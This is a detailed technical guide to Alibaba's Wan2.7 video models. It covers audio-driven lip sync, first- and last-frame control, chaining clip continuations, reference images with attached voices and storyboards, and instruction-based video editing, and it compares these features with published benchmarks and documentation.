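The other option is to supply a recording, as a WAV or MP3 file of 2 to 30 seconds and up to 15 MB. The model then generates video to go with it and matches the characters' mouths to the words. The manual demonstrates both methods with the same prompt, in which a cartoon cat general in golden armour recites a classical Chinese poem on a clifftop while an army of mice charges below. If the user doesn't supply a recording, the model also generates the general's voice.

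The model cuts off the end of a recording that is longer than the clip, and leaves the rest of the clip silent if the recording is shorter. A 12-second narration would leave the detective's last shot silent, just as he finds the clue. A 20-second narration would lose its last five seconds, perhaps in mid-sentence. It is safer to edit the recording to the exact length of the clip before uploading it.

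The silence at the end suggests that a supplied audio file becomes the entire soundtrack. Alibaba doesn't say whether the model adds its own sound effects to a recording, but if the model did, it would probably fill the silent seconds too. A customer who wants sirens behind the narration probably needs to mix them into the file.

Alibaba also doesn't say what happens when the recording and the timestamps disagree, for instance if the narrator mentions the clue at ten seconds but the script shows it at twelve. The manual lists no setting to mark a voice as off screen, so in a close-up the detective might mouth the narrator's words. The prompt can specify that he stays silent, but customers have to test whether the model follows that instruction.

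## Generating from a first frame, a last frame or an existing clip

Customers can use the image-to-video model, wan2.7-i2v, to set part of the video in advance by supplying a picture or a clip. Alibaba Cloud's *Wan image-to-video API reference* lists six permitted combinations of files, with at most one file of each kind. Any other combination returns an error.

| Files supplied | What they fix | What the model decides |
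|---|---|---|
| First frame | The opening picture | All later movement, and the sound |
| First frame, recording | The opening picture and the soundtrack | Movement, timed to the recording |
| First frame, last frame | The opening and closing pictures | The route between them, and the sound |
| First frame, last frame, recording | Both pictures and the soundtrack | The route between them, timed to the recording |
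| Opening clip | The opening seconds, including how things are moving | Everything after that, and its sound |
| Opening clip, last frame | The opening seconds and the closing picture | The route between them, and its sound |

The prompt guides whatever the input files don't determine. It can also divide the clip into shots, as with text-to-video, but the first frame sets only the start of the first shot. In one sample script from Alibaba Cloud's guide to the model, *Image-to-video 2.7*, a boy raps for five seconds before the video cuts to the cheering audience. The model has to generate the audience if the first frame doesn't show it.

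### Making a picture rap

In Alibaba's example of using a first frame with a recording, the customer supplies an MP3 of an English rap and a picture of a boy spray-painted on a concrete wall, and asks for ten seconds of video at 720p. The prompt describes the boy coming to life, rapping at high speed and striking a rapper's pose under a railway bridge at night. The picture sets his appearance and the MP3 his words, so the model mainly has to generate his movements.

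Alibaba calls the recording "driving audio" because it sets the lip movements and the timing of actions. Lip movements are harder to match. Lips close for p, b and m and open for most vowels, and a fast rapper may perform six syllables a second, which leaves five frames per syllable at 30 frames a second. Gestures need less precise timing. In music at 120 beats a minute, a beat falls every 15 frames, and an arm movement that lands one frame late still looks on time.

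This requires a recording, because a transcript doesn't show when each sound occurs. Models of this kind usually turn the recording into a set of numbers for each short slice of time and link each slice to the frames it accompanies. Alibaba hasn't disclosed whether Wan2.7 does the same. The recording doesn't show who is speaking, so if there are two people in the picture, the prompt should specify which one.

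The prompt for the boy ends with an instruction to add no other dialogue or noise, which may mean that the model sometimes adds its own sounds to a recording. But the sample files date from September 2025, so the instruction could be left over from Wan2.5-Preview.

Without a recording, the model can invent dialogue. 302.AI's *Wan2.7-Video实测* generated a Green Day concert from a picture, and the singer said "Welcome to the new American dream", a line that wasn't in the prompt. The reviewers thought the line suited the scene and that the singer still looked like himself. They preferred the movements, expressions and camera work in a clip from Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's competing model, but they judged only one clip from each model.

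### Fixing both ends of a clip

Alibaba's example of generating from a first and last frame shows a small black cat looking up at the sky. The camera starts at the cat's eye level and rises until it looks down on the cat from above. The first frame doesn't show the top of the cat's head or much of the ground behind it, so the model would have to invent both if it had no last frame. The last frame supplies the view from above, so the model only has to generate a plausible transition between the two.

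A last frame is even more useful when something appears that wasn't in the first frame. In another of Alibaba's examples, a pumpkin cracks open to reveal a small rabbit, and the last frame can show what the rabbit looks like.

The cat example also appears in Alibaba Cloud's *通义万相-首尾帧生视频API参考*, the manual for the earlier models, which always made five-second clips. Wan2.7 lets the customer choose the length, which should depend on how much the first and last frames differ. Fifteen seconds is longer than needed if the pictures are nearly alike, while a two-second clip between very different pictures will look rushed.

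Wan2.7 accepts only one picture at each end of the clip, but the underlying method may allow more. *K2V* (2026) describes an experiment with Wan2.2, whose open image-to-video model officially accepts only a first frame. The researchers replaced some of the blank frames that normally follow it with more pictures, and Wan2.2 used those too. They attribute this to the model's early training on transitions.

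*KeyFrame-Compass* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine video systems reproduce a planned series of pictures. Several of the researchers work on Kling, one of the competing systems. Each test had between 3 and 12 pictures, too many for Wan2.7's separate inputs, so the researchers supplied them as a single grid image. In clips of up to ten seconds with detailed prompts, Wan2.7 reproduced 61% of the pictures in roughly the right place. Seedance 2.0, which received the pictures separately, reproduced 96%. Four open models that also received grids stayed below 28% and often returned an almost motionless video of the grid.

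Wan2.7 therefore interprets storyboards much better than those open models. The researchers didn't give it a last frame, so the test is little evidence of how accurately it ends on one.

### Why the output can have a slightly different shape

The image-to-video model has no setting for the shape of the video. The system takes the shape from the first frame or opening clip, and the resolution setting fixes only the approximate number of pixels. Alibaba's example is a picture 750 pixels wide and 1,000 high, a ratio of 0.75. At 720p, the target is about 920,000 pixels, so the ideal size would be:

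width = √(920,000 × 0.75) ≈ 831

height = 831 / 0.75 ≈ 1,108

The width and height must both be multiples of 16, which Alibaba attributes to video encoding requirements. The actual output in the example is 816 by 1,104, a ratio of about 0.739. Alibaba Cloud describes this as the closest valid size, but 832 by 1,104 would be closer to both the target ratio and the target pixel count. The output is consistent with rounding both dimensions down to a multiple of 16.

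The difference is about 12 pixels of width, which matters mainly to customers who need an exact format. They can trim 16 rows from the height to get 816 by 1,088, which is exactly 3:4. A widescreen picture at 720p doesn't have this problem, because 1,280 and 720 are both multiples of 16.

If the system does round down, the shape shouldn't keep changing when a customer feeds the output back in, because the same calculation for an 816 by 1,104 clip gives 816 by 1,104 again.

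### Continuing a clip past one minute

When the model continues a clip, the duration setting covers the whole output, including the footage that the customer supplied:

new footage = duration − length of the supplied clip

With the duration set to 15 seconds, a 3-second clip gets 12 seconds of new video. In one of Alibaba's examples, the system adds ten seconds to a two-second clip of a man and a wooden box, making a 12-second video in which he opens the box and stares into it in horror.

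*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) distinguishes systems that add new frames after the supplied ones from systems that use the clip only as a visual guide and generate the whole event again. It puts Alibaba's later Wan 3.0 Prime in the second group. According to Alibaba's documentation, Wan2.7 belongs in the first group, since its output includes the original clip.

To make a longer video, a customer can chain several requests together. The supplied clip can be at most 10 seconds long, so a full 15-second result is too long to send back. The customer can instead do the following:

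1. Generate a 15-second clip.
2. Cut out its last three seconds and submit them as the opening clip, with the duration set to 15.
3. Remove those three seconds from the start of the result and add the 12 new seconds to the end of the video.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with each new result.

After n continuations, the video is 15 + 12n seconds long. Passing one minute therefore takes five requests, the original and four continuations, which produce a 63-second video. The customer pays for 75 seconds of output. The requests must run in sequence because each depends on the one before. Alibaba estimates one to five minutes per task, so all five take between 5 and 25 minutes if no clip has to be regenerated.

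A longer overlap would give the model more of the earlier video, but with ten seconds of overlap it would take nine continuations to reach a minute. A three-second overlap gives it very little of what came before. In another of Alibaba's examples, a baker carries glazed bread to an oven and watches it bake. If the last three seconds show him only from behind, the next request contains no picture of his face, and the model has to invent one. A continuation request can't include a separate portrait, though the reference-to-video model can combine a first frame with references.

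Sound is also hard to control, because the customer can't supply a recording with an opening clip. The baker's line, "so good", is in the prompt, and the model generates the voice. Alibaba doesn't say whether that voice would match one in the supplied clip. Music may also change at each join, so it is probably best added to the finished video. To match a character's speech to a recording partway through the chain, the customer could use the last frame of the previous clip as a new first frame, but the model would then have no information about how things were moving.

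### How errors build up, and what a last frame does about them

Each continuation starts from the model's own output. If the baker's face is slightly wrong at the end of one clip, the next clip carries the error forward and may add another. *Clean Forcing* (2026), a paper on models that generate video in successive chunks, explains that such errors are hard to avoid because these models train on clean footage but have to continue from their own imperfect output.

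Suppose that each link adds an error of size ε and keeps all the errors before it. The first link then has an error of ε, the second 2ε and the fifth 5ε. For a chain of K links, the total is

ε(1 + 2 + … + K) = εK(K + 1)/2

For the five clips in the one-minute chain, this comes to 15ε, compared with 5ε if every clip started clean. This is a pessimistic estimate, because real errors may partly cancel out. However, repeated compression can add to the errors, since each output is a compressed MP4 file that the next request processes again.

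Other commercial models also have trouble with continuation. *LongAV-Compass* (2026) tested models other than Wan2.7 on videos of at least a minute. When continuing supplied footage, Google's Veo 3.1 showed the requested events almost as well as Seedance 2.0, scoring 0.81 to Seedance's 0.88. But its continuations fit much less well with the footage before them, scoring 1.84 for continuity to Seedance's 4.76.

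A specified last frame gives each clip a target that doesn't come from the previous clip. The customer could prepare a good picture of the baker for the end of every clip, so that his face has to return to the right appearance every 12 seconds. Bendel, Bailey and colleagues used a similar idea with other models in *Goodbye Drift* (2026). They generated widely spaced frames first, then filled in the footage between them, and produced videos of more than 40 minutes without accumulating drift. Their task was easier, though, because the camera didn't move and a source video guided every frame.

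Bendel and colleagues note that a bad picture spoils all the footage that depends on it, while a bad stretch between two good pictures can be regenerated by itself. For example, if the baker has a different nose in the third picture, the model will change his nose in the video to match.

Instead of chaining clips, a customer with five good pictures could make four separate 15-second clips, each with a first and a last frame. All four could be generated at once, and errors wouldn't carry over from one to the next. The weakness is movement at the joins, because a still picture doesn't show speed or direction. *DiVA* (2026) compares an older Wan model that works from two frames with a method that also uses the preceding clip. In a user study, participants preferred the second method's transitions about 77% of the time. In one example, the Wan model made a character suddenly leave the frame and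 switch abruptly between two actions. This favours Wan2.7's combination of an opening clip and a last frame, which provides both the current movement and a target.

### Does a last frame remove the "braking"?

The "braking" in Alibaba Cloud's launch claim presumably means that movement suddenly slows near the end of a clip, though the company doesn't define the term. If the baker only has to close an oven door, for example, he may finish early and stand still for the remaining seconds. A last frame could help by giving the model a target for the movement right up to the end.

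It could also make the problem worse. If the movement would reach the target too soon, the model has to slow it down or hold the picture still. Matching a picture closely can also reduce movement. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that in ByteDance's own tests, Kling 3 Omni scored 4.31 for preserving the first frame and Seedance scored 2.71, but Kling's later movement was weaker.

The keyframe tests by Tang and colleagues offer a little evidence. One of their scores falls if a requested picture flashes past too quickly or stays nearly frozen for too long. With brief prompts, Wan2.7 scored 0.49, while the other three commercial systems scored between 0.70 and 0.83. With detailed prompts, it improved to 0.67, slightly ahead of Kling. These results aren't reassuring, but the score doesn't separate flashes from freezes, and Wan2.7 was again working from a grid. None of 302.AI's six test cases used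 a last frame or continued a clip.

Someone could test this directly by continuing the baker's clip twenty times with a last frame and twenty times without, then measuring how much the picture changes from frame to frame in the final second. If Alibaba is right, the baker should slow down abruptly only in the clips without a last frame.

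## Keeping characters and voices the same with reference material

A request to the reference-to-video model, wan2.7-r2v, can include a portrait of the baker, which a continuation request can't. In the main example in Alibaba Cloud's manual for the model, *万相2.7-参考生视频API参考*, a man sits playing a country folk song on a guitar and remarks on the nice weather. A woman walks past, puts some sunflowers on the table next to him and asks him to play the song again.

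The request contains four images and one video, in this order:

| Position | File | Name in the prompt | Voice recording attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picture of the passer-by | Image 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Video of the singer | Video 1 | Yes |
| 3 | Picture of the sunflowers | Image 2 | No |
| 4 | Picture of the guitar | Image 3 | No |
| 5 | Picture of the background, including a chair | Image 4 | No |

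The prompt uses these names instead of descriptions. The English version in Alibaba Cloud's *Reference-to-video* includes the stage direction "Image 1, holding Image 2, walks past Video 1". The prompt doesn't mention the singer's hair or the colour of the guitar, because the files show them.

The request specifies ten seconds of widescreen video at 720p, with prompt rewriting off. The two spoken lines have 14 words in English and take five to six seconds at an ordinary speaking rate, which leaves about four seconds of the song without speech. The prompt doesn't ask for several shots, but Alibaba labels the result as multi-shot, so the cuts evidently came from the model. Processing took almost 17 minutes in the manual's sample response for this scene, from April 2026, compared with Alibaba's usual estimate of one to five.

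### How the order of the files sets their numbers

Images and videos are numbered separately, in the order their files appear in the request. The singer's file is second in the list, but he is Video 1 because it is the first video. Moving his video to the end of the list would not change any of the numbers. Swapping the sunflowers and the guitar would swap Image 2 and Image 3, and an unchanged prompt would then refer to the sunflowers as the instrument he plays.

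This mistake is easy to make, and Alibaba's guide contains a version of it. The prompt displayed above the sample code has the singer holding Image 2 on the chair from Image 3, while the code has the correct numbers, 3 and 4. In the code's files, Image 2 shows a bouquet and Image 3 shows a guitar, so a customer who used those files with the displayed prompt would be referring to the bouquet as the instrument and the guitar picture as the source of the chair.

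Qianwen AI's *参考视频生成*, a guide to the June 2026 snapshot, contains another mistake. Its sample request includes two videos and a picture of a guitar, and the prompt calls the picture "Image 3", although under the guide's rule it should be Image 1. The number is probably left over from Wan2.6, which numbered all files in one sequence and called each one a character, so the guitar was character3. Alibaba Cloud's manual shows a completed task with the same prompt in Chinese, which suggests that the system doesn't reject a wrong number. The customer may only discover the mistake in the finished video.

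Customers can reduce the risk by naming the thing as well as the file. Alibaba Cloud accepts both "Image 1 in Image 2" and "the cat in Image 1 plays in the room in Image 2". The longer form is easier for a person to check, and it probably gives the model another way to identify the right file if a number is wrong. It is also necessary when only part of a picture matters, such as the chair in Image 4. If there is only one file, the customer can just write "reference image" or "reference video".

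### What fits into five references

A request needs at least one reference and can have up to five, counting images and videos together. A file that shows a character must show only that character, and Alibaba applies this rule to animals and objects too. A photograph of a string quartet would break the rule, so each of the four players needs a separate file.

Props and places use the same five slots. In the singer's scene, the sunflowers, the guitar and the background take three, which leaves two for people. Alibaba's launch claim of consistency for up to five characters therefore holds only when nothing else in the scene has a reference. Alibaba Cloud's *wan2.7-r2v*, the model's product page, describes the limit more accurately as five mixed image and video inputs.

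Suppose a customer wants five friends talking in a kitchen. The friends fill all the reference slots, so the prompt has to describe the kitchen in words, and the model may generate a different kitchen for the next clip. If each friend speaks once in a 15-second clip, they have an average of only three seconds each.

The background picture can save slots because it can include furniture, so the singer's chair has no file of its own. A customer could also photograph the guitar leaning against the chair, which would free a slot for a third person, but the guitar would then be small in the picture and the model would have less detail to copy.

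Using a video as a reference also lowers the maximum clip length. If any of the references is a video, the clip can last from 2 to 10 seconds, while with images alone it can last up to 15. Alibaba seems to have added the 15-second limit after the launch. The April 2026 version of Alibaba Cloud's guide, *参考生视频*, gives a maximum of 10 seconds for every clip from this model, although the launch announcement advertised 15 for the suite as a whole.

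The singer's scene could therefore be five seconds longer if the customer replaced the video of him with a photograph. His voice wouldn't change, because it comes from a separate recording. But a video can show him from several angles, and Alibaba Cloud says the model can copy motion characteristics. A photograph is probably enough for someone who sits still and talks, but a dancer with a distinctive style may need a video.

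A reference video can be 1 to 30 seconds long, but a longer one isn't necessarily more useful. Alibaba Cloud bills for at most five seconds of reference video, shared between the videos if there are several, and calls this a "truncation limit". It doesn't say whether the model uses the rest, so the singer's face should be clearly visible in the first few seconds in case it doesn't.

Alibaba's documents give different limits on how many of the five references can be videos. Alibaba Cloud allows all five, but Qianwen AI's guide allows only three. Alibaba Cloud's limit for Wan2.6 was also three, so Qianwen AI may not have updated its table. Alibaba recommends pictures as references for places and advises against videos of empty scenes.

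### Giving each character a voice

To give a character a particular voice, the customer attaches a WAV or MP3 recording of 1 to 10 seconds to that character's image or video. The model copies only the timbre of the recording, and the character's words come from the prompt. According to Alibaba Cloud, the model keeps lines in the prompt exactly as written. If the prompt contains no lines, the model may invent some unless the customer adds "No dialogue."

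The reference-to-video manual lists no input for a recording that supplies the words and rhythm as well as the voice, like the one used for the rapping boy. The reference-to-video model composes the music itself, so a customer who wants the singer to perform an existing song needs the image-to-video or text-to-video model.

The voice a character ends up with depends on what the customer supplies:

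| Reference | Recording attached | Voice in the new clip |
|---|---|---|
| Video with sound | No | The voice in the video |
| Video with sound | Yes | The voice in the recording |
| Picture or silent video | Yes | The voice in the recording |
| Picture or silent video | No | Presumably one that the model makes up |

The second row is useful when the video has traffic noise, or when the customer likes an actor's face but wants someone else's voice. Apart from the question of consent, a few seconds of anyone's speech is enough.

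Alibaba recommends a recording in the same language as the prompt. Its English sample for the singer's scene uses the same two recordings as the Chinese one, so one of the samples presumably doesn't follow this advice. The advice is still sensible, because a ten-second Mandarin recording gives the model no example of how the speaker would pronounce an English "th".

With two speakers, the model also has to give each line to the right person. In another of Alibaba's examples, a woman is leaning against a rusty wall when a man approaches. She asks why he still came, and he replies, "Let's talk." Each character comes from a picture paired with a voice recording, and the prompt assigns the lines to Image 1 and Image 2, which links every line to a face and a voice. If the prompt used "she" and "he" instead, the model would have to work out the links from the pictures, which would be harder if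 both characters were women.

Qianwen AI's guide lists the voice recording as one setting for the whole request, but Alibaba Cloud's sample code attaches a recording to each character. A scene with two chosen voices needs the second method.

### Telling a story with a storyboard image

A reference image can also be a storyboard, whose panels set the plot, the framing of each shot and the look of the characters. Both of Alibaba's examples have nine panels, and its documentation doesn't give a maximum.

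One example is a forest adventure in the style of a 3D cartoon. The heroes are a boy explorer with a round hat, a backpack and a short cloak, and a small flying robot with glowing blue eyes. The customer supplies the picture and a prompt that describes the style, the characters, the forest and nine shots:

1. Wide shot: sunbeams cross between the tall trees.
2. Medium shot: the boy pushes through some vines.
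3. Medium shot: the robot flies next to him and scans the way ahead with a blue light.
4. Close-up: the boy unfolds an old treasure map.
5. Close-up: his eyes light up with excitement.
6. Action shot: the two of them jump over tree roots and a stream.
7. Medium shot: a mossy treasure chest comes into view behind the vines.
8. Close-up: gold light shines from the edge of the chest.
9. Final shot: the boy and the robot look at each other in surprise in front of it.

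The text overlaps with the picture but adds what a still panel can't show. The sixth panel might show the boy in mid-air, for example, but not which way he is going or what he lands on. Alibaba Cloud tells customers they don't need to describe every panel, because the model can work out the order and fill in the rest from the key shots. Its own samples describe all nine, though, which is probably safer when the plot matters.

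The sample request is for ten seconds, so each of the nine shots lasts 1.1 seconds on average, or 33 frames, which is barely enough time to see what is on the map. Because the only reference is a picture, the customer could ask for 15 seconds, or about 1.7 seconds per shot. Nine shots may also be too many for the model to follow. At the 61% success rate that Tang and colleagues measured with picture grids, three or four of the nine panels would be missing or in the wrong place.

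A storyboard seems to be exempt from the rule of one character per file, since the boy and the robot appear in the same picture. It takes up only one of the five slots, but each character is smaller than in a portrait. In a three-by-three grid, each panel gets a ninth of the picture's area, and a face in a wide shot fills only a small part of its panel.

The customer could try adding a portrait of the boy as a second reference, so that the storyboard sets the plot and the portrait sets his face. The limits allow this, but none of Alibaba's examples shows it. Alibaba recommends using only one storyboard at a time.

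Voices are harder to control with a storyboard. In Alibaba's other example, set in a convenience store, a clerk speaks to a customer, but Alibaba lists no voice recording for him. A recording is attached to a file, and the storyboard file shows two people, so it isn't clear which of them would get the voice.

### Adding a first frame

References show what things look like but not where they are on screen. To set their positions, the customer can add one first frame, which works as it does in the image-to-video model. The request still needs at least one reference, and the prompt usually doesn't have to mention the first frame.

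In Alibaba's example, the first frame shows a blue planet from above. The camera moves in until it reaches the character from Image 1, who is eating the object from Image 2 and wondering aloud why nobody comes to play with him. The first frame sets the location, and the reference images supply the character and the object, since he may be too small to see in the first frame or missing from it.

The first frame can also show a character who has a separate reference. Alibaba Cloud suggests this for better consistency or to add a voice, since it recommends attaching recordings to references rather than to the first frame. For example, if the previous clip ended with the baker's back to the camera, the customer could use its final picture as the first frame and add a portrait of him as Image 1. The model would then have his real face to work from when he turned round, though the join might still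 be less smooth than with a continued clip.

It is unclear whether the first frame takes up one of the five slots. Alibaba Cloud's limit covers only reference images and videos, which would allow six files in total. Qianwen AI's guide limits the whole list to five, including the first frame. If Alibaba Cloud is right, the five friends could fill all five slots and the first frame could still show their kitchen.

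### What keeps a character the same within one clip

Alibaba hasn't disclosed how wan2.7-r2v uses its references. If the model places them before the video's own frames, as VACE does, every frame can draw on them directly. The singer's face would then depend on his reference video as much in the tenth second as in the first, and small errors would have less chance to build up than in a chain of continued clips. This would also help across cuts, since the reference stays available however much the picture changes.

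A model can also copy a reference too closely. *Scaling Zero-Shot Reference-to-Video Generation* (2026), a paper on another system, describes "copy-paste artifacts" as common in this kind of model. The character keeps the pose, expression or lighting of the reference even when they don't suit the scene. For example, a passer-by who smiles at the camera in her picture might keep smiling at it while she talks to the singer.

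The researchers trained their model on ordinary videos by taking random frames from each video, hiding parts of them, and using the rest as references for generating that video. Because the visible parts kept changing, the model had to learn what the subject looked like and couldn't rely on one fixed view. They also used attention masks to focus the model on the subject rather than the background, and varied the shapes of the hidden areas to reduce copying from the references.

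Whether Alibaba trained Wan2.7 this way is unknown, but the fault suggests choosing a reference with a neutral expression, even lighting and a plain background, which leave less for the model to copy by mistake. The manual also mentions support for multiple views in reference images, but doesn't explain whether this means one picture with the front, side and back of a character, or several pictures of the same character. A single picture would use fewer slots.

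### What to repeat in the next request

The manual lists no way to save a character and call it up again. Each request starts from nothing except its own files, prompt and settings. If the customer wants a second scene with the singer, the request has to include:

- the same picture or video of every character, prop and place that returns
- the same voice recordings, attached to the same characters
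- the same description of anything that has no reference, such as the time of day
- the same resolution, shape and snapshot of the model.

If the passer-by isn't in a later scene and the customer removes her picture, the sunflowers become Image 1, the guitar Image 2 and the background Image 3. The customer then has to update the image numbers before reusing the prompt from the first scene.

Even with all this, the second clip can differ in anything the model made up. The prompt describes the table next to the singer only as "the table", so the model may generate a new one unless the background picture shows it. The song may also change, because it has no reference. The customer can save a clear picture of the table from the first clip and use it as a reference in the second, which takes up a slot, or start the second clip from the last frame of the first.

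For faces, resending the original files is better than sending stills from generated clips, which could carry errors from one scene to the next, as in a chain of continuations.

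## Editing a video by written instruction

The editing model, wan2.7-videoedit, is for customers who want to change an existing clip. In one example from Alibaba Cloud's guide to the model, *视频编辑2.7*, the clip shows a character with a human body and a horse's head. The customer supplies a picture of a striped sweater and asks the model to dress the character in it. The instruction doesn't describe his pose, the setting or the camera work, because the clip already shows them.

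### What the model takes and returns

A request must include exactly one video, 2 to 10 seconds long, in MP4 or MOV format and no larger than 100 MB. The instruction can be up to 5,000 characters and the negative prompt up to 500, the same limits as in text-to-video. Alibaba Cloud lists the instruction as optional but doesn't explain what the model does with a video if there is no instruction.

Reference images are optional. Alibaba Cloud's *Wan video editing API reference* (2026) gives a limit of three on launch day, and later documentation raises it to four. Every example in the guide uses one image or none, so it isn't clear how to refer to each of four images in an instruction. The obvious thing to try is numbering them "Image 1", "Image 2" and so on, as in the reference-to-video model.

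The text-to-video model can generate a 15-second video, which is too long for the editing model. To edit the detective story, a customer would have to split it, ideally at the cut after nine seconds, and send the two parts separately. If the edit gives the detective a new coat, a picture of the coat would help keep it the same in both parts.

The model returns one MP4 file at 720p or 1080p, by default with the same length as the source and roughly the same shape. The duration setting can only shorten the clip, by cutting from the end. A separate setting changes the shape, for example from widescreen to vertical. Alibaba doesn't say whether the model then crops the picture or generates more scenery above and below it.

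Whatever the edit, the output format limits how closely the result can match the source. The model accepts 4K footage (3,840 by 2,160 pixels), but the result has at most a quarter as many pixels. The result also always has 30 frames a second, so ten seconds of film shot at the usual 24 frames a second goes from 240 frames to 300, and the new frames can't all match the old ones.

Alibaba's usual estimate of one to five minutes for an edit is sometimes too low. In two of its sample responses for five-second clips, the edits took about four minutes and nearly eleven minutes.

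### The edits Alibaba documents

The guide gives at least one sample instruction for each kind of edit. The table paraphrases these instructions and adds what the model must generate for each.

| Edit | Instruction | What the model has to generate |
|---|---|---|
| Add an object | Put a square of black chocolate in the cup | The chocolate, its shadow and its reflections |
| Remove an object | Remove the train | Whatever the train was hiding |
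| Replace an object | Change the cat to a dog | A dog that fits the cat's place and movements |
| Change the season | Make it a snowy winter, but leave the river alone | Snow on the trees and the rest of the background |
| Change the light | Turn the white light warm and keep the detail of the skin | New colours throughout |
| Change the background | Put the woman in a gym and keep her actions | Everything except the woman |
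| Change the style | Turn the whole picture into a watercolour | Every pixel, with the same layout and movement |
| Change an action | Have the man take a spoonful of soup and drink it | His arm and mouth, the spoon and the soup |
| Change an expression | Make the girl sad and have her start to cry | Her face and tears |
| Change a spoken line | Give two girls new lines in their own voices | Their speech and mouths |
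| Change the camera movement | Circle the character clockwise | Almost the whole picture |

Customers who copy examples from the English version of Alibaba Cloud's guide may run into two translation errors. The instruction "Video-to-Image: C4D Cartoon Style" reads like a request for a picture, but the Chinese original is a request to give the video the 3D cartoon style of a reference image. In the other example, the camera is supposed to tilt up while looking down, which is contradictory. In the Chinese version, it rises while looking down.

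Six of the 18 editing examples include an instruction to keep everything else the same. Without a mask, customers rely mainly on this instruction to protect the rest of the clip, but the model can't always follow it literally. One of the six examples turns a cloudy day into a sunny one. Sunshine adds shadows, brightens colours and changes reflections, so the model has to infer which of these changes the customer would expect.

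### How much of the picture has to change

Adding the chocolate can leave nearly all of the picture unchanged. In a widescreen 720p clip, an area 100 pixels square would be about 1% of each frame. The striped sweater covers more, but it is still a local edit.

How hard the train is to remove depends on whether it moves. If it passes through, frames from before and after show the trees behind it, and the model can copy them. If it stands still for the whole clip, it hides the same trees in every frame, and the model has to invent them.

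Restyling a video as a watercolour changes every pixel, but people should still stand in the same places and move at the same moments. A fair check would compare outlines and movement between the two clips, because even a perfect edit would score badly in a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

Moving the woman to a gym requires the model to invent most of the scene. She can stay as she was, but her edges have to blend into the new background, and the gym's lights should affect her skin and clothes. 302.AI tried a similar edit, moving a person to a table tennis match. The person stayed consistent, but the new background had garbled lettering, distorted bystanders and a ball that sometimes vanished.

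Moving the camera in a circle around the character preserves the least of the source video. If the source shows her only from the front, the model has to generate the back of her head and the part of the room behind the original camera. The light also has to change, because a window that was behind her ends up behind the camera. The new video mainly keeps her appearance, her actions and the part of the room that the source shows. The instruction is a few words long, like the one for the chocolate, but it requires a largely new video.

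### Copying an action, a camera movement or an effect

The model can also use the source clip as an example to imitate. Alibaba calls this "video migration" and lists it as a separate task from editing. The guide has four examples:

- A person in a reference image imitates the actions of the person in the clip.
- Five people in a clip become five people who sing and play instruments at a roadside stall.
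- A woman from a reference image walks the red carpet at an awards ceremony, filmed with the fast camera movement of the source clip.
- A special effect from the clip appears on a woman from a reference image, who is standing in a street.

This is closer to generation than to editing, because almost nothing visible in the source clip needs to appear in the result. In the red carpet example, the woman comes from the picture, the ceremony comes from the instruction, and only the camera's path and speed come from the clip. Keeping the original background would be a fault, so resemblance to the source isn't a useful measure. A fair test would check how closely the camera movement matches the clip's and whether the woman still looks like her picture.

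Copying movement also involves adapting it. If a tall dancer's steps are given to a small child, the child's feet can't follow the same paths across the screen, or she would slide or overstretch. The model has to separate the steps from the body that performed them. It also has to adapt camera movements, since a path that suited a narrow alley might run into a wall at an awards ceremony. 302.AI tested this with one continuous shot that follows a woman down an alley and then enters a bar without her, and judged Wan2.7's copy of the camera work poor.

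Requests to change a clip and requests to imitate one have the same format, with the clip in the same place and no setting to mark its role. Only the wording indicates which task is intended. "Put the woman from the image in the video" could mean either, so it is safer to specify what to copy and where the new scene takes place, as most of Alibaba's examples do.

A request can contain only one video, so a customer can't apply one clip's camera movement to another, or copy a dance from one clip onto a person in another. The person who will perform the dance has to come from a still image, and the model then generates the rest of the scene.

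### Changing what someone says

Alibaba's example of dialogue editing uses a clip of two girls. The instruction is to keep the voices and tone but change the left girl's line to "Mom, what color is this?" and the right girl's to "It's green, baby".

The model first has to identify the speakers, so the instruction specifies left and right. It then has to generate the new words in the original voices and change the mouths to match. If a girl's lips are open in the source when she should be saying the b in "baby", the model has to close them. Her eyes, hair and hands can stay the same, although a nod that emphasised a word in the original line may now come at the wrong moment.

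The new words also have to fit the original timing. At an ordinary speaking rate, the first line takes about two seconds and the second a little over one. The customer can't lengthen the clip, so a much longer line has to be spoken faster, start earlier or run into the reply. This would often be a problem when translating dialogue, since the translation may have more syllables than the original. Alibaba doesn't say how the model divides the time between speakers.

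Unlike the reference-to-video model, the editing model doesn't accept a separate voice recording. Its only sample of a person's voice is the clip being edited, which may contain just a few words over traffic noise. If the person doesn't speak in the clip, the model would have to make up a voice.

The customer also can't supply an actor's recording of the new line. The image-to-video model does accept a recording, according to Alibaba Cloud's *图生视频2.7*, so the customer could regenerate the performance from the clip's first frame. The lips would follow the actor's delivery, but all the original movement after that frame would be lost.

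### Keeping or regenerating the sound

The audio_setting option has two values. With "origin", the result keeps the source clip's sound. With "auto", the default, the model may generate new audio if the instruction describes sound. Otherwise, according to the launch manual, it keeps the original audio, though the current Chinese manual says only that it may do so.

For the chocolate edit, "origin" is the safe choice because the sound shouldn't need to change. It is less suitable for removing the train, because the rumble would remain. The customer could use "auto" and ask the model to remove the noise as well, but Alibaba doesn't say whether the model can take out one sound and leave the others. The model may regenerate the entire soundtrack, including any music or speech.

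Changing a spoken line requires the "auto" setting, because "origin" keeps the old words. If the customer chose "origin" by mistake, the girls' lips might match the new lines while the audio played the old ones.

According to the guide's specifications, whether the output has sound depends on the source. This suggests that the model can't add dialogue to a silent clip, though none of the examples tests this.

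### How the older model used functions and masks

Alibaba still documents its earlier editing model in Alibaba Cloud's *Video editing 2.1*. This is the cloud version of VACE, and its name is wanx2.1-vace-plus in China and wan2.1-vace-plus elsewhere. Qianwen's *General video editing* covers the two models side by side:

| | wan2.7-videoedit | wan2.1-vace-plus |
|---|---|---|
| How to choose the task | Written instruction | One of five named functions |
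| How to mark the area to change | In words | With a mask |
| Longest result | 10 s | 5 s |
| Highest resolution | 1080p | 720p |
| Sound | Yes | No |

The five functions combine reference images into a new clip, repaint a clip, edit part of it, lengthen it, or widen the picture. Choosing the wrong function gives the wrong kind of result even if the prompt is well written.

For a local edit, the customer supplies a black-and-white picture as the mask. The model changes the white area and leaves the black area unchanged. One mask can cover the whole clip because, by default, the white area follows its target from frame to frame. The customer can instead keep the white area fixed in place, which would suit a sign on a wall filmed by a camera that doesn't move. For full control, they can supply a mask video.

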